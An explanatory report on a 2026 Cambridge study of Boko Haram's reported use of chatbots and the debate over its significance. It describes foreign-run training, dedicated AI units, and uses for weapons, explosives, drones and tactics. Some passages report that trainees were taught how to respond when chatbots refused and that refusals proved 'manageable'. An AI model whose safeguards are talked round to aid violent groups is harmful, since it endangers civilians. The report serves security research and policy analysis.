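# Boko Haram's reported use of AI: the evidence and the dispute over what it means

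## The news, the group and the tools

Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, mainly in the north-east and around Lake Chad. On 2 December 2026 Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, published *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* by Antonia Juelich, International Security Lead at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy (CASP). Juelich (2026) argues that Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and day-to-day operations, that other terrorist groups will do the same, and that AI companies' safety measures lag behind them.

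Most of the evidence had been public for five months when the December article appeared. CASP published Juelich's study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, on 10 July 2026, and the New York Times ran a story on it the same day, as ASIS International noted in *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Newspapers and agencies in Africa, Europe and Asia followed within a week. Juelich then discussed her fieldwork on two podcasts, War on the Rocks' *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (Juelich and Field, 2026) on 28 August and Lawfare's *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) on 1 September. The December article opens with a newer event, a test of four chatbots that the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November, and adds proposals for governments and companies.

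The events predate all of these dates. Juelich interviewed former members of the group in summer 2025 and early 2026, and they described what they had seen before they left. On the Lawfare podcast, she put the period at 2023 to early or mid-2025. That range may run too late, since only one of the former fighters could speak about 2025, according to an Agence France-Presse report that eNCA carried as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. An article from December 2026 therefore describes how people used chatbots between 2023 and mid-2025 at the latest. AI companies have since replaced those models with far more capable ones, and the companies told Juelich that their safeguards have also improved.

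### Boko Haram and its two factions

Boko Haram began in 2002 as a sect around Mohammed Yusuf, a Salafi imam. Salafis are Sunni Muslims who seek a return to the practice of the first Muslims. According to Mapping Militants, a research database of armed groups, the sect aimed to oppose Western education and establish an Islamic state in Nigeria, at first without violence. "Boko Haram" is a nickname in Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria, and roughly means "Western education is forbidden". In 2009 the group rose against the government. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Boko Haram/Islamic State West Africa Province*, Yusuf died in the uprising and his deputy, Abubakar Shekau, succeeded him.

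Under Shekau the sect became an insurgent army and took the formal name Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Shekau sought foreign patrons early on. Bukarti (2022) writes that the group gained money and weapons by pledging allegiance to al-Qaeda, but that the two later split over the group's brutality, including its attacks on Muslim civilians. Al-Qaeda loyalists left and formed a splinter group, Ansaru. The United States listed Boko Haram as a foreign terrorist organisation in November 2013. In March 2015 the group joined the Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that then governed large parts of Iraq and Syria, and became its West Africa Province.

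That arrangement lasted about seventeen months. In August 2016 the Islamic State removed Shekau as head of the province and appointed Abu Musab al-Barnawi, a son of the founder. Shekau rejected the decision and revived JAS as a separate force, while al-Barnawi kept the Islamic State's backing and the name Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). According to Modern Ghana's *Boko Haram factfile*, the quarrel was over Shekau's indiscriminate killing of Muslim civilians and use of women and children as suicide bombers. The two organisations have been enemies since. *Boko Haram*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Foucher, 2024), discusses ISWAP under the heading of hierarchy and governance and describes JAS as "enclaves of plunder and jihad".

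In mid-May 2021 ISWAP attacked the JAS stronghold in Sambisa Forest, in the south of Borno state. Shekau died in the assault and JAS disintegrated, according to the *Methodology for Coding Boko Haram and ISWAP Factions* by ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts. The Hudson Institute describes what remained as a set of autonomous units. Yet by March 2024 JAS had taken most of the Lake Chad islands that ISWAP had held, according to Crisis Group's *JAS vs. ISWAP* (2024).

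Many journalists use "Boko Haram" only for JAS and treat ISWAP as a separate group. Juelich uses the name for both, and it has that wider meaning here unless one faction is named. The distinction between the factions matters for the AI story because former members of both spoke to her, and the two had different foreign contacts.

Both factions have grown stronger recently. In *Unseen advances, quiet offensives*, a report for the research organisation Good Governance Africa, Samuel (2025) counted more than 300 incidents in the region in the first months of 2025 and at least 16 military bases that ISWAP overran in half a year. In *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) attributed more than 200 attacks and at least 500 deaths to ISWAP alone since the start of 2025. In May 2026, Alexander Palmer of the Center for Strategic and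 International Studies, a Washington think tank, still described the Islamic State in Nigeria as "on the march" in the Washington Examiner's *ISIS on the march in Nigeria after years on defense*.

According to Juelich's study, the conflict has killed about 43,000 people, displaced around 3.1 million and left more than 4 million severely short of food in the Lake Chad Basin. The death toll covers the whole conflict, not only people the insurgents killed.

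The group's existing organisation and its contact with jihadists abroad make the later claims about AI easier to picture. According to the ISS, both factions run specialised services with their own leaders, including a police force and networks of informants, and military commanders each have around 400 fighters. Members were using satellite phones, social media and messaging apps for propaganda and intelligence well before anyone reported an AI unit. The ISS also reports that trainers from North Africa, the Middle East and Chechnya have visited the Lake Chad islands, and a video that ISWAP released in December 2024 shows a foreign instructor teaching fighters to use heavy weapons. According to the accounts Juelich collected, AI instruction reached the camps in much the same way.

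### Chatbots, safeguards and uplift

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary written language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what should come next. The user's typed request is called a prompt. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* lists the six products that former members named to Juelich: ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, Grok from xAI, Meta AI, and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Juelich uses "frontier AI" to mean products of this class, built on the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

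A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from helping with harm. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They also filter what goes in and comes out, use staff and software to watch for suspicious use, and close accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both described such safeguards to the Washington Examiner for *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI said it can also block accounts related to an offending one and work with law enforcement.

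No company tries to block everything a terrorist might ask, because much useful information is dual-use, meaning it has both ordinary and harmful uses. A chatbot that refused to give advice on repairing vehicles, for example, would be useless to mechanics. Juelich accepts this, but she told Agence France-Presse that safeguards should have worked on requests about explosives and did not.

Jailbreaking a model means getting it to answer a request that its safeguards should block. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as "attempts by a malicious actor to prompt the model into providing disallowed content", as quoted in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). An attempt doesn't have to involve hacking in the usual sense, since the user types into the same text box as everyone else.

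An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers produced by training, are available for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own hardware and retrain it, and the developer has no account to watch or close. Analysts at the Atlantic Council therefore worry about open models retrained without safety filters. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models. But the former members talked about accounts and paid subscriptions, which suggests they used ordinary online services, where the companies could in principle have seen their activity.

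Uplift, the hardest of these terms, means how much better someone can do something with AI than with the best other help available, such as a search engine, a manual or an experienced colleague. If a mechanic in the camp could have given the same answer in an hour, the chatbot's uplift is the hour saved. ASIS International's summary of the study uses the term more loosely, for an improvement in capabilities or outcomes that does not need significantly more resources. Almost any useful answer meets that definition. Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, raised the stricter question when speaking to DW, asking whether an AI system gives people anything they could not have found elsewhere. A good deal of the disagreement over Boko Haram comes from people answering whether AI helped the group when their opponents asked whether it gave the group anything it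 could not get elsewhere, or the reverse.

### Jihadist use of AI before July 2026

Before the Cambridge study, most of what outsiders knew about jihadists' use of AI concerned propaganda. The day after the study came out, DW wrote that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had used AI mainly for propaganda over the previous three to four years, producing videos, memes, podcasts and disinformation.

In one of the first documented cases, Meili Criezis, a doctoral student at American University, found in February 2024 that the Islamic State was using AI-made images to get past social media filters, BISI reports in *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools*. The best-known case followed the Islamic State's attack on a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, when videos circulated in which an AI-generated newsreader presented the massacre as part of a wider war (Policy Interns, 2024). The videos belonged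 to a media programme called News Harvest. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, its artificial presenters imitated the look of CNN and Al Jazeera and delivered material in several languages.

AI was attractive because it saved labour. An analyst quoted in ADF Magazine (2026) said one person could now produce in hours what had once taken writers, editors, translators and narrators weeks. Supporters could do the same without the organisation's help, and many did. Juelich said on the Lawfare podcast that unofficial media outlets and online sympathisers adopted AI well before most of the groups themselves. Some sympathisers objected that the tools were un-Islamic because developers had trained them on Western voices and faces.

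The Islamic State's own media outlets were wary for a different reason. On 15 April 2025 the Qiman Electronic Foundation, one of the most prominent, released "A Guide to AI Tools and Their Dangers" in English and Arabic. BISI describes the main concern as privacy, because a user who types questions into a chatbot gives data to a company. Voice of Khorasan, another Islamic State outlet, published its own guidance on using AI the same year. These documents show that the Islamic State expected its followers to use chatbots and wanted them to be careful, but they are weak evidence of what its commanders were doing.

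Published work on Africa reported little use of AI by terrorist groups. In June 2025, a contributor to GNET (2025), the site of the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, wrote that groups there were only beginning to use AI and with little sophistication, and cited ISWAP's use of it to edit videos and written messages. According to Juelich's later account, ISWAP had by then been receiving AI training for about two years. In December 2025, *Making nightmares into reality*, an Associated Press report by Klepper (2025), still described militant groups as experimenting with AI without being sure what to do with it.

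Reports of attackers using AI had begun to increase before July 2026, though they mostly involved people acting alone or in small cells. In a December 2025 analysis cited by DW, the publication Militant Wire reported a notable rise that year in attacks and plots by people who had used AI for research and planning, in countries including the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. Investigators in such cases can seize a suspect's devices, and an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings increasingly include the suspect's AI chat logs.

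Few laptops are seized in Sambisa Forest. *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (France 24, 2026) reports that researchers studying such groups had relied mostly on traces in internet forums and Telegram channels. Propaganda appears there because people post it for others to see, but a commander who asks a chatbot about a broken vehicle leaves no trace in those channels. The earlier consensus was therefore well founded on propaganda but covered almost nothing else. Juelich, who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, went to north-east Nigeria and interviewed former members.

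## What former members told the Cambridge study

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday. She therefore met at least some of them more than once and could go back over what they had told her earlier.

The interviews can show what the group used chatbots for and how it organised that use, but not how common each use was, because the 27 interviewees are people whom one researcher managed to reach, not a random sample of fighters. Juelich also didn't try to measure how much AI improved the group's abilities.

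Reaching even 27 interviewees took a long time. Juelich told France 24 that people are generally reluctant to talk about the subject, and that the interviews were possible only because of her long previous work on the group. Even then, she had to build trust before former members would talk openly.

The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports. Their rank matters because, by their own account, the group kept chatbots away from ordinary fighters, who might have known only that a commander took a question away and came back with an answer. Even among the 27, some seem to have been more directly involved in using chatbots than others. One former member told Juelich "We used it a lot", while another described what "they" would do when they did not understand something.

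### When the interviews took place

Some published accounts contradict the dates Juelich gives for her fieldwork. The Washington Examiner supports her dates, placing the fieldwork in 2025 and 2026. Two reports from July 2026 are also consistent with them. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) and a New York Times passage that the link blog skybrian reproduces both say the interviews took place over the past year.

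Two other accounts give earlier dates for the interviews. The staff summary in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 dates the most recent to mid-2025.

Juelich's own dates are the most reliable, since she did the interviewing and the dates in three other publications match hers. The range in Small Wars Journal almost exactly matches the years of AI use that the study covers, as eNCA gives them, so the journal's staff probably mistook the years the interviewees described for the years when they were interviewed. France 24's date could be a similar mistake, or it could refer only to the first round of fieldwork.

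Most of the AI use that the former members described dates from 2024, according to ASIS International. ADF Magazine says they were last involved with the group that year. The time between events and interviews varied considerably. Someone who spoke in early 2026 about a training session in 2023 was recalling something at least two years old.

### Foreign trainers

The former members said ISWAP's skill with chatbots came from abroad. Islamic State operatives began training the faction in about 2023, in person and online, and worked in several locations, ASIS International reports. The former members described repeated visits up to 2025.

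One former commander described such a session to Juelich, and Chow retells his account. Dozens of members sat in a room around a big screen while visitors, whom they called "the white guys", showed them how to use the leading chatbots. The commander said the workshop took place in 2023 or 2024 and recalled seeing OpenAI's logo there for the first time. HSToday mentions a session for around 30 to 50 people, with leaders and selected fighters from all over ISWAP's territory. The numbers are close, so this may well be the same event, but the two accounts are not enough to confirm it.

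The trainers' identity is less certain than their presence. Chow calls them "likely" members of the Islamic State's network. The evidence for the link is testimony. Interviewees repeatedly named the wider Islamic State movement as the source of their training, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. The nickname gives little indication of where the trainers came from. The ISS has reported foreign instructors from several regions on the Lake Chad islands, and fighters from Borno might have used the nickname for any of them.

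The visitors supplied laptops with privacy and encryption software installed, and they or their contacts set up accounts and paid subscriptions for several chatbots. The lessons covered how to question a chatbot and how to respond when it refused. Trainees could ask for more help after the visitors left.

The training is compatible with the privacy warning that an Islamic State outlet gave its followers in April 2025, since the trainers brought software meant to protect privacy. An organisation can tell scattered supporters to be careful with a tool while giving chosen commanders the means to use it more safely.

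According to HSToday, JAS also received training, but from different jihadist contacts. It is very unlikely to have joined ISWAP's sessions, since the two factions were fighting each other. The claim that the Islamic State organised the teaching is therefore much better supported for ISWAP than for JAS. But former members of both factions described much the same arrangement, which makes their accounts harder to dismiss as one faction's boast.

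Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI is spreading through the same channels that armed groups have long used to pass on weapons skills, battlefield tactics and experience with drones.

### The AI units

Both factions set up special units to work with chatbots, which may have reduced the risk of losing the skill when a trained commander died or defected. Former commanders told Juelich that the units had between five and 20 members, according to ASIS International. In the most detailed press account of such a unit, published by the Dominican Republic Post, a former JAS commander told her that 23 people worked in a solar-powered room, where they answered questions, analysed information and taught senior commanders who gathered around a laptop.

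Twenty people is not many for a movement of this size, but the factions chose people they could not easily spare, including engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Their expertise may also have made the chatbots more useful. Models in 2023 and 2024 often gave wrong answers confidently, and an experienced engineer is more likely to notice a mistake than a commander with no technical background.

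According to HSToday, members of the units put questions to the chatbots, turned the output into advice commanders could act on, and trained other commanders. They worked behind the front line. They also managed the accounts and subscriptions, with help from contacts outside Nigeria who had links to the Islamic State.

Most fighters never used the tools themselves. A fighter with a problem sent a question to a commander or to the unit, where someone consulted a chatbot and passed the answer back the same way. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders wanted to keep control over the tools, so they restricted access to trusted, trained operators and to certain ranks. A few accounts could therefore serve many fighters, and the number of people typing questions would not reliably show how many received answers.

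Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them as they worked and went back to the chatbot whenever they ran into difficulty, the Dominican Republic Post reports. The factions recruited bomb-makers, among others, into the units, so those with laptops may have been members, which would be consistent with the restriction. If every workshop had worked this way, though, access would have been fairly loose.

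Juelich calls this use of AI "institutionalised". She told Agence France-Presse that it went beyond individual commanders who had discovered chatbots, and pointed to the dedicated units and organised training. A unit with its own staff, laptops, subscriptions and rules of access can replace a commander who leaves, so the practice can last longer than if it relied on one commander's private interest. The 27 people who spoke to Juelich had all left, and on their account the units did not depend on any of them.

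### What the group used chatbots for

The units ran accounts on several of the six chatbots interviewees named, so the group could use them side by side. Members could type or speak their questions.

The uses began well before an attack. Insurgents who overrun army bases, as ISWAP often has, come away with equipment they have never handled. Former members said they used chatbots to identify captured military hardware and to find out why a weapon was not working. ASIS International mentions one case in which members learned to maintain and operate stolen specialised firearms. This is among the easiest of the reported uses to believe, because a group that captures a weapon usually gets neither the instructors nor the manuals that an army uses to train its recruits.

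The most serious reported uses involved explosives. Former members said chatbots helped them improve devices they already made and introduced them to new types, according to Agence France-Presse. A former JAS commander credited AI with making the group's explosions more powerful, while others said they wanted to build bombs that killed fewer of their own people. Some interviewees said they had used AI to improve armed drones. The chatbots refused some requests about weapons and attacks, but former members described the refusals as manageable, and one former ISWAP commander claimed the group had always got an answer in the end.

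Members also consulted chatbots on tactics and strategy, and Small Wars Journal reports that they wanted to plan faster and more accurately. A former ISWAP fighter said that the group used AI to study battlefield tactics in the hope of losing fewer men, and that the advice it received included attacking with smaller units.

Some former members said that the group also asked for advice during operations and adjusted its tactics in response. This is harder to picture than the other uses because the AI units sat behind the front, so a question would have had to reach them and the answer get back in time. It is possible, since members had satellite phones and messaging apps, but it seems more likely in a siege or a long engagement than in an hour-long raid.

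After an attack, members went over what had gone wrong and asked a chatbot for suggestions. Professional armies routinely hold such reviews. A chatbot can help with one even if it knows nothing about the battle, because someone must first set out what happened in order. It is impossible to tell from the accounts how much of the benefit came from the chatbot's reply and how much from describing the failure.

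The remaining categories are operational security, which means keeping plans, movements and communications hidden from the enemy, and logistics, which covers transport, supplies and repairs. Reporters have paid less attention to these uses than to the bombs, though these are closer to what Juelich regards as the main pattern. She told the Washington Examiner that chatbots served the group as an "operational assistant" for everyday questions, and that members understood AI as a general-purpose technology they could apply to whatever came up. The group also continued its older use of AI for propaganda, since Chow lists that among the things former fighters said AI had helped with.

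Members liked that chatbots gave step-by-step instructions and could answer a specific question. Juelich told Agence France-Presse that this was new compared with the internet and the advice of experienced commanders, both of which the group already had. One former member said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

### The trenches

In the study's best-known story, trenches that soldiers had dug around their fortified bases held up ISWAP's attacks. The New York Times opened its report with this episode. In the passage skybrian quotes, the fighters regrouped after a failed assault and asked AI for help before trying again.

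A former ISWAP member told Juelich that his group had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and wanted to do the same over a trench, so they used AI to learn how. He said they practised many times, and "the next time we attacked, we could jump".

Eighteen fighters died during the training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, which attributes the story to a former ISWAP commander named Munzir. If those figures are right, the results fell far short of the accuracy that the other former fighter praised. Whatever the chatbot told them, the group still learned the manoeuvre largely by trial and error, and its commanders accepted the deaths.

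In this account, ISWAP got the idea from a film and the instructions from a chatbot, and its fighters supplied the motorcycles and riders. The instructions would have been useless without the rest. The request was dual-use, since stunt riders and hobbyists also ask how to jump a motorcycle over a gap, and an insurgent can ask in the same words without mentioning a base or an attack.

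## The case that terrorist use of AI is a present and underrated threat

Juelich argues that Boko Haram, an organised armed group, got practical help from frontier AI for roughly two years while most specialists were studying propaganda, and that other groups can get the same help. She told Chow that this is "very much a current national security problem", and that the stakes have risen because the models are now much more capable. Her argument doesn't depend on chatbots having given Boko Haram a weapon it couldn't have built without them.

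### The argument and its supporters

The Lawfare article states the position broadly. Juelich writes there that terrorist groups have long recognised what AI systems can do for them, while the US government is only slowly waking up to the risk. Of Boko Haram, the line under the headline reads: "They're just the start." The detailed steps come from her study and from the interviews she gave about it in the summer. The full argument has four premises:

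1. Boko Haram already uses AI for military operations as well as propaganda.
2. The group has organised this use, so the skill outlasts any one member.
3. Knowledge of how to use AI travels between jihadist groups along routes that already carry weapons skills.
4. AI companies built their safeguards with lone users in mind.

Juelich concludes that governments and companies are behind a threat that exists now.

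Operational use has the most support from outside the interviews. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025), published by Militant Wire, analyses the rise in AI-assisted plots. According to Small Wars Journal, the plotters used AI for research and planning, and also to visualise scenarios and get interactive step-by-step guidance. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the Cambridge study reinforced her own research, in which terrorists used AI for surveillance, target selection and basic bomb-making guidance more than for futuristic weapons. Neither the Militant Wire analysis nor Hersman's account confirms anything about Boko Haram in particular. The evidence for that group's operational use is still the testimony of 27 former members.

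Only the interviews support the claim that the group has organised its use of AI. Plots by individuals can't confirm it, since one person with a phone doesn't need an AI unit. The claim matters a great deal because security forces often try to weaken an armed group by killing or arresting its few specialists.

There is independent evidence for the routes, but not that anyone used them to teach AI. Tricia Bacon, a professor at American University who studies terrorist organisations, described a similar case on the podcast with Byman and colleagues. As she understands it, members of al-Shabaab, the jihadist insurgency in Somalia, learned to use drones from the Houthis in Yemen and are now training others at home. The foreign instructors whom the ISS reported on the Lake Chad islands are another example. People who already travel to teach weapons skills probably teach other things too, but only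 Juelich's interviewees say that these instructors taught Boko Haram to use chatbots.

The premise about safeguards is harder to establish, because it is partly about what AI companies had in mind, which former fighters can't know. They can say only that refusals did not stop them. Juelich infers from their accounts that companies face coached networks as well as isolated users. In the study's announcement, which HSToday carried, she urged companies to test their systems against groups that share methods and "keep coming back". OpenAI's statement that it can block accounts related to an offending one suggests that it had given some thought to groups. The interviews support the narrower claim that the safeguards of 2023 to 2025 did not reliably stop trained users.

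A co-founder of Cinder, which provides safety infrastructure to AI companies, gives a separate reason to doubt those safeguards. He writes in War on the Rocks that freely available models run on fairly simple devices, outside the security practices of the leading laboratories. He doesn't consider terrorism the most profound risk from AI but thinks it "should receive more attention than it gets". He discloses a commercial interest in the subject. His point about free models doesn't rely on the interviews, but it doesn't show that Boko Haram ran such models itself.

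According to the notes to Juelich and Field's podcast, terrorist groups adopted frontier AI faster than most governments did. That would show that governments were slower to use the technology, not that they were slow to counter its misuse. The word "now" in the conclusion also requires an inference, since the testimony ends in mid-2025 at the latest. Juelich acknowledges this gap and says she worries about what other groups have been doing in the meantime. Her reasoning is plausible, because a group that had built a unit around chatbots would have little reason to abandon it as the models improved. But AI companies have been changing their safeguards over the same period, and interviews about 2024 can't show which side has gained more since.

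### Why researchers watching the internet missed it

The study's most direct criticism of earlier work is that assessments limited to propaganda underestimated terrorists' use of AI. Juelich attributes this partly to the available data, which was mostly what jihadists and their supporters chose to post.

Much of that material came from sympathisers, whose arguments over whether AI was un-Islamic contributed to the view that jihadists were slow to adopt it. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that there is a "big disconnect" between what some groups present publicly and what they do, and that the groups have reasons to hide their use of AI that their online supporters may not share. Supporters' religious objections are therefore poor evidence of whether a commander would use AI to repair a captured weapon.

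Boko Haram's internal rules would have further hidden its use of AI. According to Juelich, the group relies heavily on coercion and doesn't trust its foot soldiers, so it restricts their access to phones, the internet and AI. The foot soldiers, who were the most likely to gossip online about a new tool, were therefore less likely than other members to have used it or to have a phone.

The specialists' training also mattered. Byman said that many experts on terrorism and technology had built their skills by studying social media, where nobody would see a group improving a bomb. Juelich thinks people often misunderstand AI as a very smart chatbot and an extension of social media. Someone who sees it that way will naturally ask what terrorists publish with it. Broekaert and Webber observe that much of the research was about propaganda, bot networks and chatbots meant to radicalise people.

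Other researchers tested what AI models could do in theory, but Juelich told the Washington Examiner that this work, too, left "very little evidence on what was happening on the ground". Researchers can learn from such tests whether a model will answer a dangerous question, but not whether anyone in Borno has asked it.

AI companies and intelligence agencies might have seen more. Hersman pointed out that companies may notice suspicious behaviour by users and agencies may hold classified reports, but nobody has a secure way to combine these with outside research. A company might see a question about a vehicle without knowing that the person asking belongs to an insurgency. An agency that knows who the person is might never see the question.

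Former members could supply the context missing from chat logs. Some had been in the room when others used the tools, and they could describe how a fighter's question reached a commander and what the group did with the answer. They could also describe ordinary uses that no filter would flag. Interviews are less reliable than logs on what the chatbot wrote, since an interviewee may not remember it or know whether it was correct. Hersman said of such evidence that "sitting alone, it's not perfect", but that it could become very valuable when combined with other intelligence.

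All this explains well why earlier researchers could have missed Boko Haram's use of AI. It is a much weaker reason to believe that other groups are hiding their own use of AI, because a group that doesn't use chatbots would probably also say nothing about them online.

### Gains short of a breakthrough

Juelich calls her subject the "operational middle ground" between propaganda and catastrophic weapons. She told Byman and colleagues that for now she mostly sees "compounding efficiency gains". For example, members who seized an unfamiliar weapon used to contact people in their network and wait for advice or for a trainer to visit. Later, they took the weapon back to camp, where commanders asked a chatbot. The group captures many new types of weapon, so the time saved on each one adds up.

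She also objects to counting a capability as new only if no one has had it before. Armed drones were new to ISWAP, though not to warfare. Former members told her that the faction had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign help before AI gave them the specific answers they needed. She argues that small gains can be enough for a group to solve a problem that had been holding it back. If analysts look only for weapons that no terrorist has ever had, they will miss this kind of progress.

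The drone story also shows how hard it is to prove AI's effect, because the faction had already had lessons, research and practice before the chatbot helped, and any of these might have contributed more than the chatbot did. Juelich accepts that it is hard to credit AI with a group's growing strength when so much else is changing.

### Interest in mass-casualty weapons

Juelich's findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are easy to overstate. According to HSToday, some former members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons. The Decoder quotes a passage in which Juelich reports that some also said the group had considered such weapons in the past. These findings concern former members' attitudes and earlier discussions inside the organisation.

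The same passage states that "Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional", and ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has been able to acquire CBRN weapons. Chow's article, by contrast, refers to terrorists' enthusiasm for using AI to help develop mass-casualty weapons. This goes further than The Decoder, which describes enthusiasm for AI in general.

Juelich said on the Lawfare podcast that biological weapons had apparently come up among the leadership, where they were controversial and seemed out of reach. The leaders disagreed about whether to release such a weapon, but not about whether to acquire one. She warned against underestimating the appeal of a "poor man's nuke" that would give a group enormous leverage. Leaders who would never release a pathogen among their own neighbours might still want one as a threat.

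*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives an account of restraint that would lead one to expect this kind of disagreement. It argues that terrorist groups with close ties to local people have reason to avoid catastrophic violence, because they depend on those people for recruits, resources and legitimacy. This restraint is probably stronger in ISWAP, which broke with Shekau over the killing of Muslim civilians, than in JAS. The paper also notes that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to building a weapon, and that material and organisational barriers remain even as AI appears to lower the knowledge barrier. But it also gives Juelich some support, because it treats the transfer of capabilities out of conflict zones as one possible route to catastrophic terrorism.

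Juelich said a biological weapon still requires laboratory work, facilities and materials, even with a chatbot's help, and she considers chemical weapons the more realistic danger at present. She is concerned because al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have both tried to build chemical and biological weapons before, and AI could make such attempts easier.

Bacon shares the concern, but only for a small number of groups. She asked what AI might have done for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, or for al-Qaeda in the 1990s, when it was experimenting with gas in its camps. Both organisations wanted such weapons and already had some scientific ability. If Boko Haram's leaders thought biological weapons were out of reach, they were much further from having them, and the interviews are better evidence of curiosity than of a weapons programme.

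### The neglect of guns and explosives

Some of Juelich's allies think the attention given to CBRN is part of the problem. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made this argument in *Overlooking the obvious*, published by Breaking Defense in September 2026. He writes that terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives, while attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare. He concludes that AI is most likely to cause harm by making the attacks terrorists already carry out more effective.

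Brobst infers the companies' priorities from their public actions. Over the past year they have hired many people for safety roles related to CBRN weapons. They also refer to these weapons repeatedly in their risk reports and fund outside organisations that work on them. He finds relatively little similar activity on conventional weapons, though he notes that law enforcement described the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

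Brobst compares pairs of attacks to show how much knowledge can matter. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, far more than the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and the Islamic State's attacks in Paris in 2015 killed 130, against 14 in San Bernardino the same year. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which he thinks AI could improve. The comparison is suggestive, but the Paris attackers also had the support of a large organisation, and the Oklahoma City bombers learned what they needed from military training and printed books.

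He argues that even when such information is already public, making it easier to get raises the chance that someone will use it. He imagines militants in Africa who capture a heavy machine gun and use AI to translate the manual into their own language. Juelich's interviewees described something very close to this as routine.

"Neglect" may be too strong a word for the companies' approach. The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic described to the Washington Examiner cover weapons and violence in general, and Anthropic mentioned explosives. A count of specialist hires would miss staff who work on violence in general, so Brobst's evidence is better evidence of the companies' emphasis than of their total effort. There is also a reason to emphasize CBRN threats, since one successful biological attack could kill more people than many years of bombings. Brobst calls the CBRN work laudable and wants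 the companies to give conventional threats similar importance.

Breaking Defense supports Juelich's conclusion that companies are behind, but it adds little independent evidence about Boko Haram because Brobst relies on Juelich's study for that. Brobst and Juelich also differ over whom the companies have overlooked. Brobst thinks easier access to information matters most for lone attackers and small cells with no larger organisation to help them. Juelich is more worried about trained networks, which already have instructors and experienced bomb-makers and so may gain less from any single answer.

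## The case that AI changes terrorism only gradually

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI, but argue that it mostly helps groups do familiar things a little faster or better. They also argue that experience, discipline and supplies still matter far more than good advice.

Those who expect gradual change made most of this case before the Cambridge study came out, or on the same day, so they couldn't take its interviews into account. Their statements about how little evidence there was depend on what was known about Boko Haram at the time, but their general reasons for expecting slow change don't.

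### What a chatbot lets a terrorist do

Some sceptics start from affordance theory, which the psychologist James J. Gibson developed to describe what an environment offers a person or an animal. A tree, for example, can offer food, a lookout or an escape from a predator. In technology, an affordance is something a tool lets its users do, including things its designers never intended, as when a terrorist drives a delivery van into a crowd.

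What someone can do with a tool depends on the person as well as the tool. A chatbot that explains a technical procedure is more useful to an engineer with a workshop than to a teenager with a phone. People can also believe a tool lets them do something it doesn't, which theorists call a false affordance. A fluent but mistaken answer about explosives would be a dangerous example.

Boko Haram seems to have had this problem. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that former members had received inaccurate answers and sometimes had to "supplement with our brain". The former members also described people dying in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the members had carried them out badly.

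In May 2026, two months before the Cambridge study, sceptical researchers applied affordance theory to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. They considered what the technology can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and what it achieves. They found clear gains in efficiency. Propagandists can translate and illustrate material more quickly, and someone studying a target can get through public information faster than with a search engine. But terrorists could already research targets from a laptop, and the researchers found little evidence that AI had significantly improved their ability to carry out attacks.

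They were more doubtful about recruitment and new methods of attack. People usually become terrorists through a messy process that involves other people, and no one had shown how a chatbot could automate it. Many scenarios also described AI helping to invent a new weapon, but little research showed how anyone would get from a chatbot's answer to a working weapon.

Internet access is another limit. Chatbots are cheap and easy to use, but in early 2025 only about 13 per cent of people in Chad, one of the countries around the lake, used the internet. Boko Haram's AI units would avoid much of this problem, because most fighters would not need their own connection.

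"Little evidence" is weak reassurance if few people have looked for it. Tyler Houser and Beidi Dong's systematic review of research on AI and terrorism covered 28 studies, and only one discussed, in passing, how easier access to information might help terrorists. Former Boko Haram members mostly described using chatbots to get information, so researchers had hardly studied the use that mattered most in this case.

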